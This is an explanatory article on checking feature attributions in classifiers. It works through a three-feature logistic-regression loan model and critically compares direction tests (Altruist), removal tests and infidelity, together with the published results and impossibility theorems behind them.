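# Checking feature attributions in classifiers: class-flipping counterfactuals and probability-shift tests

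## What a feature attribution claims and how it can be checked

A feature attribution is a list of scores describing the part each input feature played in one prediction of a machine-learning model. For a model that decides loan applications, the features might include income and debt, and the attribution for one applicant would give each a score. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine one practical use. US law requires lenders to state their main reasons for refusing credit, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using the groups of features with the largest scores as those reasons.

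An attribution can be wrong about the model. The methods that compute it usually rely on approximations, and different methods often produce different lists for the same prediction. Researchers therefore check attributions by changing one or more input features and observing how the model responds. A probability-shift test compares the change in the predicted probability with the change that the scores imply. A flip test scores the attribution by whether, or how soon, editing the top-ranked features changes the predicted class. Using either test requires understanding how a model gets from features to a class and what a score means.

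### From input to class

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. Many classifiers first compute a number that can take any value, then convert it into a probability, then compare the probability with a cut-off. Logistic regression is the simplest of this kind: it multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Here is a small loan model with three features:

logit = 0.5 + 1.2 × income − 1.0 × debt + 0.4 × tenure

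The features are standardised, so zero is the average applicant's value and one unit is one standard deviation. Values run from −3 to 3. The logit is the log-odds of approval, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of the class "approve". Solving for p gives p = 1/(1 + e^(−logit)).

An applicant with income 1, debt −0.5 and tenure −1 has an above-average income, rather little debt and a short tenure. The logit is 0.5 + 1.2 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 1.8, so the probability of approval is 0.858. The last step is to compare this probability with the decision threshold, the probability at which the class changes. With a threshold of 0.5, which corresponds to a logit of 0, the class is "approve".

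The threshold is separate from the formula. A cautious bank could set it at 0.9 (a logit of about 2.2) and refuse this applicant without changing any weights, and an attribution computed from the logit or the probability would stay the same.

The conversion from logit to probability also matters because it is nonlinear. Raising the logit from 0 to 1 increases the probability from 0.5 to 0.731, while raising it from 3 to 4 increases the probability only from 0.953 to 0.982. In logistic regression, the effects of the features add up on the logit scale but not on the probability scale. A deep network may also output a logit, but that logit is rarely a simple sum of feature effects. With more than two classes, the network computes one logit per class and normally picks the class with the highest probability.

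### Three meanings of a score

A score can state a feature's **contribution**, which is how much the feature added to the output relative to a baseline, the reference value that stands for the feature being absent. For the loan model, a natural baseline is the average applicant, who has all features at 0, a logit of 0.5 and a 0.622 probability of approval. Each contribution is the feature's weight times its distance from the mean: +1.2 for income, +0.5 for debt and −0.4 for tenure. These sum to 1.3, the gap between the applicant's logit of 1.8 and the baseline's 0.5. The literature calls this property completeness, and according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), it gives the size and sign of a score their meaning.

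A different baseline gives different contributions. Suppose we compare the applicant with someone exactly on the threshold, who has average income and tenure but debt of 0.5. That person's logit is 0, the applicant's debt now contributes +1.0 instead of +0.5, and the contributions sum to 1.8. Both sets of contributions are correct for their baselines. In lending, the official interpretation of the US credit rules gives two examples of how to find the reasons for a refusal. One compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, the other with all applicants. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a baseline near the passing score, since the lender's notice has to explain why it refused the application rather than approved it. The Wells Fargo researchers allowed for that choice, but their illustration used a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature.

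A score can instead describe the **slope**, or how fast the output changes as the feature moves slightly from its current value. This is the gradient, and in a linear model it is the feature's weight. The table compares the two meanings for the same applicant.

| Feature | Value | Contribution to the logit (baseline: mean) | Slope of the logit | Slope of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +0.146 |
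| Debt | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −0.122 |
| Tenure | −1 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.049 |

For debt and tenure, the contribution and the slope have opposite signs. The applicant's low debt helped the application, so its contribution is +0.5, but more debt would hurt it, so the slope is −1.0. Reading a contribution as a slope therefore gives the wrong direction for two of the three features.

In a curved model, a gradient and a comparison with a baseline can also give a feature attributions of very different sizes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), works through the function 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. The output rises by 0.993 between the baseline x = 0 and x = 1, and the comparison with the baseline attributes that whole rise to the feature. But the curve has flattened by x = 1, where its slope is only 0.034, so the gradient makes the feature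 look almost irrelevant. The gradient correctly describes the effect of small changes in x, but it is a very poor measure of how much the feature contributed to the output.

**Rank.** The weakest reading keeps only the order of the features, usually by absolute size. For this applicant, ranking by contribution and ranking by slope both give the order income, debt, tenure, but the two rankings can differ for other applicants. With the same debt and tenure but an income of 0.1, income would have the smallest contribution, 0.12, and still have the steepest slope. A rank also does not show how far the output should move after an edit, and a rank by absolute size does not show the direction either.

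Shanklin and colleagues point out that the same list can be read as a prediction of how the output changes, as a ranking, or, through its top few entries, as a selection of the features that matter. The numbers alone do not determine which reading is right, so whoever runs a check has to choose one. A list of slopes can fail a test designed for contributions even if every slope is correct.

### Where the scores come from

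SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, produces contributions. It starts from the model's average output, brings in the applicant's features one at a time, and records how much the expected output changes at each step. Because the change can depend on which features are already in, SHAP averages over every possible order. (The averages are Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players.)

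For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that this averaging reduces to a feature's weight times its distance from the mean, which gives +1.2, +0.5 and −0.4. For the loan model's probability, with absent features set to their means, a feature's contribution also depends on the order in which features are added. Income adds between 0.169 and 0.261, depending on which features came before it, and 0.217 on average. So an attribution needs both a stated scale and a stated baseline.

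*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduces integrated gradients, a method that also yields contributions. It accumulates the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, so the scores sum to the difference in output between the two. For the flattened curve above, it recovers the full 0.993. The gradient of the loan model's logit is the same everywhere, so with the mean as baseline the method gives the same scores as SHAP.

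*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, which splits the input into pieces, such as words or image patches, and generates many copies with some pieces missing. It queries the model on each copy, gives more weight to copies closer to the original, and fits a linear model with a limited number of features to the resulting probabilities. The fitted weights are the scores. They are also slopes, but the step is the presence or absence of a piece rather than a small change in a number. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is strongly curved even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

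A SHAP contribution is an average, so it may not equal the effect of changing a single feature. In an additive model, resetting income to its mean lowers the logit by exactly income's contribution, but when features interact, the two amounts can differ greatly. Shanklin and colleagues construct a credit model in which a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley averaging splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries, even though correcting either of the unlisted factors alone would remove the whole 4.

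### Checking without an answer key

A classifier's predictions can be tested against the true labels, but Sarpong and Commey state that there is no ground-truth attribution to test against, and that attribution methods do not agree closely enough for one to serve as the reference for another. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

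Even a model that can be read directly may have more than one correct attribution. The loan model is one line long, yet it has two correct lists of contributions, one for each baseline. There are correct scores to check against only once someone has fixed the meaning of the scores, the scale and the baseline. Even then, computing them may be impractical for a large network, because the number of model evaluations needed for exact Shapley values doubles with every added feature.

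Researchers can sometimes set up a test in which they know part of the correct answer. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews so that each prediction used at most ten features, then counted how many of those features an explanation recovered. LIME consistently recovered more than 90 per cent. Bastings and colleagues, whose protocol Sarpong and Commey describe, plant a telltale word in the training data, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether the attribution ranks it near the top. Both designs let researchers know which features a model uses, but not how large each score should be. They can't be used on a model that is already in service.

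People cannot check an attribution by judging whether it looks sensible. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a text classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. The explanation for one post highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no bearing on religion. But "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class, so the word did help predict the class. The explanation looked absurd because the classifier was bad, but a reader might well have blamed the explanation instead.

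Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model does, as opposed to how convincing it looks. That definition is too loose to measure. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a tighter one, in which an attribution is faithful only with respect to a stated family of edits and a stated tolerance. The scores must predict the observed effects of those edits to within the tolerance, and the edits must be of a kind that appeared in the model's training. Defining faithfulness in this relative way seems right, because the same scores can be accurate about small changes in income and useless about deleting income altogether. Calling the scores "faithful" without specifying the edits would hide that difference.

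To check an attribution, an evaluator edits some features of the original input, queries the model on both versions and compares the responses with what the attribution implies. This requires no access to the model's internals. Checks differ in the edits they make and in which response counts as success.

Resetting the loan applicant's income from 1 to its mean of 0 lowers the logit from 1.8 to 0.6 and the probability of approval from 0.858 to 0.646. The logit falls by exactly the 1.2 that the attribution assigned to income, so the probability moves as claimed. The score would also pass a direction test, which checks only whether the probability rises, falls or stays the same.

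The class does not change, so the applicant still gets the loan, even though the edit removed the largest contribution on the list. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) point out more generally that a large contribution does not imply that changing the feature is either necessary or sufficient for a different outcome. Finding out what would produce a refusal requires searching for a counterfactual, an edited input as close as possible to the original that receives a different class. The answer depends on the threshold as well as the scores.

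## Testing whether the probability moves in the claimed direction

A direction test checks whether the sign of each attribution score matches the direction the probability moves after an edit. The main difficulty is deciding what a sign implies, because a positive contribution and a positive slope imply different things about the same edit.

### One edit up and one edit down

*Altruist* (Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas, 2022) describes a direction test for models that take tables of numbers. The test is meant to imitate a user who receives an explanation and then tries slightly different values to see whether the model behaves as the explanation suggests.

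The procedure handles one feature at a time. It keeps only the sign of the feature's score, which can be positive, negative or zero. It then makes two copies of the input, one with the feature raised and one with it lowered, leaves everything else alone, and queries the model on both. This is the truth table for the responses:

| Sign of the score | After raising the feature | After lowering the feature |
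|---|---|---|
| Positive | Probability rises | Probability falls |
| Negative | Probability falls | Probability rises |
| Zero | Probability stays put | Probability stays put |

A score is untruthful unless both responses match the table. "Stays put" means the probability changes by no more than a tolerance, which is 0.01 by default. Altruist removes the untruthful scores from the explanation and explains why in sentences. If the user supplies explanations from several methods, Altruist keeps the one with the fewest untruthful scores.

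To set the size of its edits to a feature, Altruist randomly draws a number from a normal distribution with the feature's mean and standard deviation, and takes the distance between that number and the mean. It adds this distance to the feature's value for one edit and subtracts it for the other. If a new value lies outside the range in the training data, Altruist moves it to the nearest edge of that range.

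The rule produces fairly large edits, although Mollas and colleagues call them small. A normal draw is on average √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations from its mean, and almost a third of draws are more than one standard deviation away. In the loan model, a typical pair of edits would raise the applicant's income from 1 to 1.8 and lower it from 1 to 0.2. Because the size of the edits is random, the same score for a curved model can pass on one run and fail on the next.

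In *Truthful Meta-Explanations for Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2022), Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas define truthfulness as the share of an input's features whose scores pass the test. They also extend the test to other kinds of data, such as images, where they lighten or darken a patch, and text, where they can only delete a word. To save computation, they make at most two edits per feature and assume that a model that behaves monotonically at the two edited values also does so in between. The test can't confirm that assumption, because it would miss a dip between the original value and an edited one.

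The follow-up also changes the tolerance, and its formula conflicts with its own worked example. If P is the original prediction, P′ the prediction after the edit and δ the tolerance, the formula counts the prediction as rising when P − P′ < δ and as falling when P − P′ > −δ. An unchanged prediction meets both conditions, so it can't make a positive or a negative score fail. In the worked example, however, a feature has a positive score and the original prediction is 0.7. Raising the feature lifts the prediction to 0.85, but Mollas and colleagues judge the score untruthful because lowering the feature leaves the prediction stable.

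The published results fit the formula better than the example. For integrated gradients on medical reports, the average number of failing words drops from 21.2 with no tolerance to 0.6 with a tolerance of 0.01. If words with non-zero scores failed when the prediction stayed stable, a wider tolerance should have produced more failures. A pass in the follow-up may therefore mean only that the probability did not move clearly in the wrong direction.

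### What the test found

One case in *Altruist* shows that a direction test can expose a wrong sign without any change of class. A support vector machine classifier gave a banknote an 81.45% probability of being fake, and LIME assigned a negative score to the feature "variance". Raising variance from 0.38 to 0.74 increased the probability to 93.49%, and lowering it to 0.02 reduced the probability to 56.46%. Both responses contradict the negative score, but the predicted class was "fake" all three times. The edits were small. Each changed variance by 0.36, about an eighth of a standard deviation, and the random rule would produce edits that small only about one time in ten.

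A second case is less convincing. For a logistic regression on the same data, Mollas and colleagues report that LIME gave a positive score to a feature that was already at its maximum, so they could only lower it. The probability fell from 47% to 8.01%. They count this as an error, but by their own truth table, the probability should fall when a feature with a positive score is lowered.

They then ran the test on four kinds of model and three datasets. Averaged over the 36 combinations of model, dataset and explanation method, 43.79% of the scores failed. The table gives the failure rates for the two kinds of model that also produce their own scores. Permutation importance, one of the methods, shuffles a feature's values across the dataset and measures how much the model's performance drops.

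| Model and dataset | LIME | SHAP | Permutation importance | Model's own scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, banknotes | 49.74% | 37.30% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Logistic regression, heart disease | 61.71% | 51.79% | 38.46% | 0.00% |
| Logistic regression, census income | 18.54% | 23.96% | 17.18% | 0.00% |
| Random forest, banknotes | 91.56% | 77.90% | 87.54% | 91.27% |
| Random forest, heart disease | 76.61% | 75.98% | 84.87% | 73.87% |
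| Random forest, census income | 70.01% | 13.08% | 24.83% | 62.61% |

In the follow-up, Mollas and colleagues first checked the test itself by training networks with no hidden layers, whose weights are exactly the slopes, and testing those weights. None failed on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, a set of satellite images, at most 1.29 of about 30 patches per image failed on average. These failures occurred because pixels near the limit of their brightness range could not move as far as the other pixels in their patch. The check shows that correct slopes pass the test, but it did not include correct contributions.

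They then tested explanations of deeper networks, with random scores for comparison. The table shows the average number of failing features per input for the networks they designed for each dataset.

| Dataset (features per input) | Random scores | LIME | Integrated gradients | Combined explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine sensors (14) | 8.34 | 11.46 | 4.09 | 2.87 |
| Credit card applications (12) | 5.59 | 6.49 | 4.45 | 1.36 |
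| Hurricane damage images (about 30) | 19.29 | 20.73 | 18.09 | 11.70 |
| Medical reports (about 48) | 5.16 | 4.33 | 4.31 | 0.50 |

LIME did worse than random scores on three of the four datasets. On the engine data, it failed so much more often than chance that noise is an unlikely cause. A systematic mismatch between the signs and the edits seems more plausible. Integrated gradients did much better than random scores on the engine data but only slightly better on the images. (The text gives the tolerance for these results as 0.001, but the figures match the results that Mollas and colleagues list elsewhere for 0.0001.)

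The combined explanation does best by a wide margin, but the comparison is circular because Mollas and colleagues use the truthfulness test both to build the explanation and to grade it. For each feature, they test every method's score, discard the scores that fail and choose among the rest. If no score passes, they enter a zero. The version in *Altruist* has a similar advantage because it picks the explanation with the fewest failures for each input, so on average it cannot have more failures than the best single method.

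Random scores were one of the four inputs to the combined explanation, and removing them raised the average number of failures on credit card applications from 1.36 to 2.37. Mollas and colleagues take this as a sign that their method can find correct elements even in noisy explanations. But a random score that passes is just a guess that the test has already confirmed, and the two edits would have revealed the correct sign without any explanation. The evaluation is therefore circular, and a fair one would need edits that weren't used to choose the scores.

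### Correct contributions can fail

The loan model shows the main weakness of the up-and-down test. The applicant's original probability of approval is 0.858. The table shows the probability after raising or lowering each feature by 0.8 standard deviations (the average change under Altruist's rule) and after resetting the feature to its mean.

| Feature | Contribution | Slope | Raised by 0.8 | Lowered by 0.8 | Reset to mean |
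|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +1.2 | +1.2 | 0.940 | 0.698 | 0.646 |
| Debt | +0.5 | −1.0 | 0.731 | 0.931 | 0.786 |
| Tenure | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0.893 | 0.815 | 0.900 |

Debt has a positive contribution, so by the truth table, raising debt should raise the probability. Instead the probability falls to 0.731. Tenure has a negative contribution, but raising it increases the probability to 0.893. Only income passes, so the attribution has a truthfulness of one third even though all three contributions are exact. The slopes pass the test for all three features.

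Resetting features to their means reverses the result for the contributions, and all three now pass on the same model and applicant. A positive contribution means that the feature's value raised the output above the baseline, so resetting the feature should lower the probability, as it does for income and debt. Tenure's contribution is negative, so resetting tenure should raise the probability, and it does.

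The contributions for debt and tenure fail the up-and-down test because both values lie below the mean, where a linear model's contribution and weight have opposite signs. A contribution also fails when the value is exactly at the mean. An applicant with average income gets a contribution of 0 for income, which implies that editing income should not change the probability. But income has a weight of +1.2, so any edit to it will change the probability.

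This probably explains much of SHAP's failure on logistic regression in the *Altruist* results. A logistic regression's own weights are slopes, and none of them failed on any dataset. SHAP's scores are contributions, so even perfectly computed ones should fail for most features that lie below their means. If the features are roughly symmetric, that would be about half of them, which is close to the 51.79% on the heart data and not far from the 37.30% on the banknotes. The rate on the census data may be lower because many of the 80 features there had weights of zero, and a zero score for an unused feature passes under either reading. Mollas and colleagues do not separate the failures above the mean from those below it, so this explanation is an inference, although anyone with the code could check it.

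LIME may have the same problem. If it scores a feature by whether the applicant's particular value is present, a low debt can receive a positive score because it helps the applicant, and that score will fail the test when debt goes up.

Random forests raise a different problem. A forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, and a tree's output changes only when a feature crosses one of the tree's cut-points, so an edit that crosses none leaves the probability unchanged. In *Altruist*, every non-zero score fails if the probability doesn't change. A non-zero score also fails when all the trees agree completely, because the probability is then 1 and one of the score's two edits requires it to rise. Logistic regression doesn't have this second problem because its probability never quite reaches 1.

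Steps probably don't explain everything. Edits of 0.8 standard deviations should cross many cut-points in the banknote forest, which uses only four features. The forest's own scores also come from a procedure similar to permutation importance, which measures how much the model depends on a feature and need not indicate a direction. But the census results suggest that flat predictions do matter, because 70.01% of LIME's scores failed and only 13.08% of SHAP's did on the same forest. If the forest ignores many of the features, small non-zero scores for them will fail while zeros will pass. Reporting how many edits left the probability unchanged would show how much the steps contribute.

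Mollas and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP does not assume a monotonic relation between a feature and the prediction, but argue that users read its scores as if it did. In the follow-up, they illustrate this with a woman whose loan application scores 70 and fails because it needs 75. The explanation she receives gives her co-applicant's income a small importance. She replaces the co-applicant with someone who earns a little more, but the score stays at 70, so she concludes that the explanation was untruthful.

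This is a reasonable defence if the test is meant to measure how badly a user would be misled. An applicant who sees "debt: +0.5" might well conclude that more debt would help. But truthfulness then depends on how the user reads the explanation as well as on the explanation itself. The defence also assumes that users read the scores this way, which neither paper tests. And the number itself needs no correction, so the remedy for the loan applicant would be a better label, such as "your low debt helped".

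### Why no conversion works in general

In the loan model, dividing a feature's contribution by the feature's distance from the baseline gives the slope. For debt, +0.5 divided by −0.5 gives the correct slope of −1.0. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that neither this conversion nor any other is reliable once models are flexible enough.

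Their theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

A user sees the scores for one input and wants to choose between two hypotheses about how the output behaves when one feature moves within a small interval around its current value. For example, the output might be rising or falling. The user can apply any rule to the scores, including one that involves chance. Bilodeau and colleagues measure the rule by its specificity, the probability of accepting "rising" when it is true, and its sensitivity, the probability of rejecting it when "falling" is true. Both refer to the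 worst case over all the models that fit the hypothesis. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss reaches this limit with 0.5 for each, while a perfect rule would give 1 for each. The attribution is therefore not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, with at least part of the baseline data outside the small interval. If the baseline is the training data, a single example outside the interval is enough. Second, the model class must be able to combine the behaviour in question inside the interval with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can do this but linear models can't, so the theorem doesn't apply to the loan model, where dividing by the distance works.

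Completeness ties a score to the baseline, so changing the model near the baseline changes the score, even if the model stays the same around the input. In their proof, Bilodeau and colleagues fix the model's behaviour inside the interval and adjust the slopes of the straight pieces outside it to give the score any chosen value. Every local behaviour can therefore occur with every score. A rising model and a falling model can have identical scores, so any rule that uses only the scores must treat them the same way.

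Suppose two models use income as their only feature, and an applicant with income 1 is compared with a baseline of income 0. In the first model, the logit rises in a straight line from 0.6 at the baseline to 1.8 at the applicant's income, and keeps rising. In the second, it rises from 0.6 to 2.1 at income 0.7, then falls, passing through 1.8 at income 1. By completeness, income's contribution is 1.2 in both models, but a small increase in income would raise the applicant's logit in the first model and lower it in the second.

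A worst-case theorem does not show how often such models arise in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider a very simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They show that at x = 1, under a condition on the baseline, the sign of a complete and linear attribution differs from the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. For example, if n = 2 and the baseline has a mean of 0 and an average square of 0.6, the attribution is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30 per cent of the time.

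Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can perfectly distinguish models that are sensitive to a feature from ones that are much less sensitive, if the interval is small enough. The theorem is therefore not an argument against every attribution method. Complete and linear methods, however, have no guarantee for this task, however small the interval.

They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks and sampled 20 test inputs. To find the true direction, they varied a feature by up to 10 per cent of its range on either side of its original value, and compared the average output above that value with the average below it. They then tried to predict the direction from whether the attribution score exceeded a threshold. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients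 and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on the images.

These experiments partly repeat the mismatch in the loan model, because they treat a high contribution as a sign that raising the feature will help, whichever side of the baseline the value is on. Integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its mean, which fits this explanation. Every value lies above the minimum, so in a linear model each contribution has the same sign as the slope. If the loan model's baseline is −3 for every feature, the contributions become +4.8 for income, −2.5 for debt and +0.8 for tenure, and all three pass the up-and-down test. Bilodeau and colleagues did not try dividing the scores by the distance from the baseline. Their theorem rules out a guarantee for that correction, but the correction might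 still have improved the results on nearly linear networks.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly about the behaviour of interest. Suppose the user wants to know whether a 5 per cent change in a feature can move the output by more than 1 per cent, and the model's output never changes faster than its input. For ten features that can change together, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect this more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. Altruist uses only two queries per feature because it assumes monotonic behaviour. These are also direct queries, and for a user who only wants to know which way the probability moves, their results are more useful than the attribution scores being tested.

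The later *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) proves that for each attribution in a family that includes Shapley values, there are two sets of features that the scores can't reliably compare. This limits the use of the scores for ranking, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem limits what can be inferred from them about the effect of changing a feature.

### Removing the top feature

Removing a feature tests its contribution better than raising and lowering its value. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) designed a removal test for neural networks that use attention. These networks compute weights that determine how much each word or image region influences the next step of the calculation, and researchers often present the weights as an explanation.

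The Faithfulness Violation Test selects the feature with the largest absolute score, removes it and records the drop in the probability of the originally predicted class:

ΔC = probability before removal − probability after removal

If the score is positive, ΔC should be positive, because removing a feature that supports the prediction should lower the prediction's probability. If the score is negative, ΔC should be negative. A violation occurs when the score and ΔC have opposite signs. Liu and colleagues remove features in three ways, by deleting the word or region, setting its attention weight to zero, and replacing it with a neutral placeholder. They use several methods and average the results because removing a feature can produce an unrealistic input.

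They tested nine explanation methods on nine datasets and included random scores for comparison. The table shows some of the average violation rates for older attention networks and for transformers, which are deeper and rely mainly on attention.

| Explanation | Older attention networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Raw attention weights | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
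| Attention × gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |
| Attention × gradient, over all layers | – | 21.2% |

On transformers, raw attention weights were barely better than random scores. Integrated gradients performed well on the older networks but lost most of its advantage on transformers. Liu and colleagues suspected that the number of layers was the cause. When they added layers to the older networks, violations increased for almost every method.

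Raw attention weights are never negative, so they can't mark a feature as opposing the prediction. Liu and colleagues tested whether this explains raw attention's violations by multiplying the weights by either the sign or the absolute size of the gradient. On a topic classification dataset, raw attention had a violation rate of 28 per cent. Multiplying by the sign reduced the rate to 18 per cent, which they take as evidence that an explanation needs to show direction. But multiplying by the absolute size instead reduced it to 7 per cent, although the scores were still never negative. The size can change which feature ranks first, and a better choice of top feature is more likely to support the prediction. A low violation rate can therefore reflect a better ranking as well as better signs.

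The test has no tolerance, so a tiny change in the wrong direction counts as much as a large one. It also covers only one feature per input. In the loan model, income ranks first in both the list of contributions and the list of slopes, and resetting it to the mean lowers the probability. Both lists therefore pass, even though they give opposite signs to debt and tenure. For contributions, applying the removal test to every feature would be more informative and would take one query per feature.

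Liu and colleagues also found that existing measures based on the size of the change did not detect violations. On two visual question-answering networks, raw attention had violation rates of around 40 per cent but still did well on some of these measures. The "prediction gap" that Shanklin and colleagues include in their comparison shows how this can happen. It adds random noise to the top-ranked features, much as Altruist does, but averages the absolute change in probability, so increases and decreases count equally. If features are ranked by the absolute size of their scores, reversing the sign of every score would not change the result.

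### Direction checks in 2025 and 2026

*An ML-based Approach to Predicting Software Change Dependencies* (2025) studies OpenStack, a large software project. It measures the direction of each feature's effect on a model's predictions but doesn't use the result to grade an attribution. The researchers create an artificial input with every feature at its median, raise one feature by one standard deviation and record whether the probability goes up or down. This measures the direction directly from the model, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. However, it tests only one step from one artificial input, and a feature that interacts with others could have the opposite effect on a real input.

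*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses direction to check a testing procedure. It applies SHAP to features found inside a language model by a sparse autoencoder, a tool for breaking a network's internal activity into simpler parts. If the SHAP scores barely correlate with the effects of editing these features, the attribution could be wrong, or the procedure could be failing to detect a correct one.

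To tell these apart, the researchers construct pairs of sentences with a known difference in sentiment. They choose sentences with exactly one word from a list of positive and negative words, and delete that word. A second such word would still carry sentiment after the deletion. Removing a positive word should lower the model's preference for "positive" over "negative", measured as a difference between logits. In other pairs, they add a short clause with a sentiment word to sentences that had none. If the procedure can't recover the effect of these edits, a low correlation on ordinary text is weak evidence against SHAP. The control also depends on the language model responding to the words in the usual way, because the expected direction comes from what they mean to people.

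## Testing how far the probability moves

A direction test ignores the size of a score. If the loan model's attribution gave income +0.01 and debt +50, every sign would still be right, and resetting each feature to its mean would reveal no error. Other probability-shift tests use the size or order of the scores. Infidelity requires the scores to predict exactly how far the probability moves, while faithfulness correlation requires only that the predicted and observed changes rise and fall together. Monotonicity, deletion and insertion curves, comprehensiveness and ERASER sufficiency depend only on how the scores rank the features.

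The table shows how the model responds when some of the loan applicant's features return to their means. A negative drop is a rise.

| Features reset to their means | Drop in logit | Probability afterwards | Drop in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.2 | 0.646 | 0.212 |
| Debt | 0.5 | 0.786 | 0.072 |
| Tenure | −0.4 | 0.900 | −0.042 |
| Income and debt | 1.7 | 0.525 | 0.333 |
| Income and tenure | 0.8 | 0.731 | 0.127 |
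| Debt and tenure | 0.1 | 0.846 | 0.013 |
| All three | 1.3 | 0.622 | 0.236 |

The probability drops don't add up the way the logit drops do. Resetting income and debt together lowers the probability by 0.333, but resetting them separately gives drops of 0.2125 and 0.0723, which total only 0.285. No list of three scores can therefore predict all seven probability drops exactly by adding them.

### Predicting exact amounts

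Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) introduced infidelity in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. The test takes an attribution φ, a model f, an input x and a distribution of edits. Each edit I lists the amounts to subtract from the features, and

infidelity = average of (φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

The term φ·I multiplies each score by the amount subtracted from its feature and adds up the results. The sum is the drop the attribution predicts, and the square brackets contain the observed drop. Infidelity is therefore the mean squared error between the two, with zero as a perfect result and no upper limit.

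The scores in the formula must be slopes, because the formula multiplies them by the size of the edit. Resetting debt from −0.5 to 0 means subtracting −0.5, and debt's slope of −1.0 correctly predicts a logit drop of 0.5. Debt's contribution of +0.5 is already the amount it adds to the logit, so multiplying it by −0.5 gives a wrong prediction of −0.25. Yeh and colleagues say that evaluators should compare the two types of score separately. When features are reset one at a time, the loan model's exact logit contributions have an infidelity of 0.40 if they aren't converted to slopes, and 0 if they are.

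The next table treats each score as an amount, so the predicted drop in probability is the sum of the scores of the features reset to their means.

| Scores for income, debt and tenure | Logit, one feature at a time | Probability, one feature at a time | Probability, two at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit contributions (1.2, 0.5, −0.4) | 0 | 0.429 | 0.776 |
| Single-feature probability drops (0.212, 0.072, −0.042) | 0.429 | 0 | 0.0015 |
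| SHAP contributions to the probability (0.217, 0.090, −0.071) | 0.414 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Zero for every feature | 0.617 | 0.017 | 0.042 |

When the test measures changes in probability, assigning zero to every feature scores far better than using the exact logit contributions. The contributions are correct, but they are in logits rather than probability. Multiplying all three by 0.166 would cut their infidelity from 0.429 to 0.0003.

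The choice of edits also affects which attribution scores best. When features return to their means one at a time, the single-feature drops have zero infidelity, because they are exactly what the test measures. When features return two at a time, the single-feature drops have about four times the infidelity of SHAP. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that the gradient minimises infidelity for tiny edits to single features, and that Shapley values minimise it when random subsets are removed, with very small and very large subsets weighted most heavily. If the only edit removes every feature, any complete attribution has zero infidelity, even one that assigns the applicant's whole 1.3 logits to tenure.

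For some models, no set of attribution scores can predict the change in output for every removal, however the scores are scaled. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that outputs 1 if either of two features is present. When both are present, removing one changes nothing, so each score should be 0, but removing both lowers the output by 1, so the scores should sum to 1. The paper uses this example to argue against sensitivity-n, a test that requires the scores of the removed features to sum to the change in output. Infidelity has the same problem if its edits include both the single removals and the joint one.

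### Choosing between probabilities and logits

A small change in the logit changes the probability by about p(1 − p) times as much. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.122 for the loan applicant, and 0.002 when p is 0.998. Near 0 and 1 the probability is saturated, so even a large change in the logit may barely move it.

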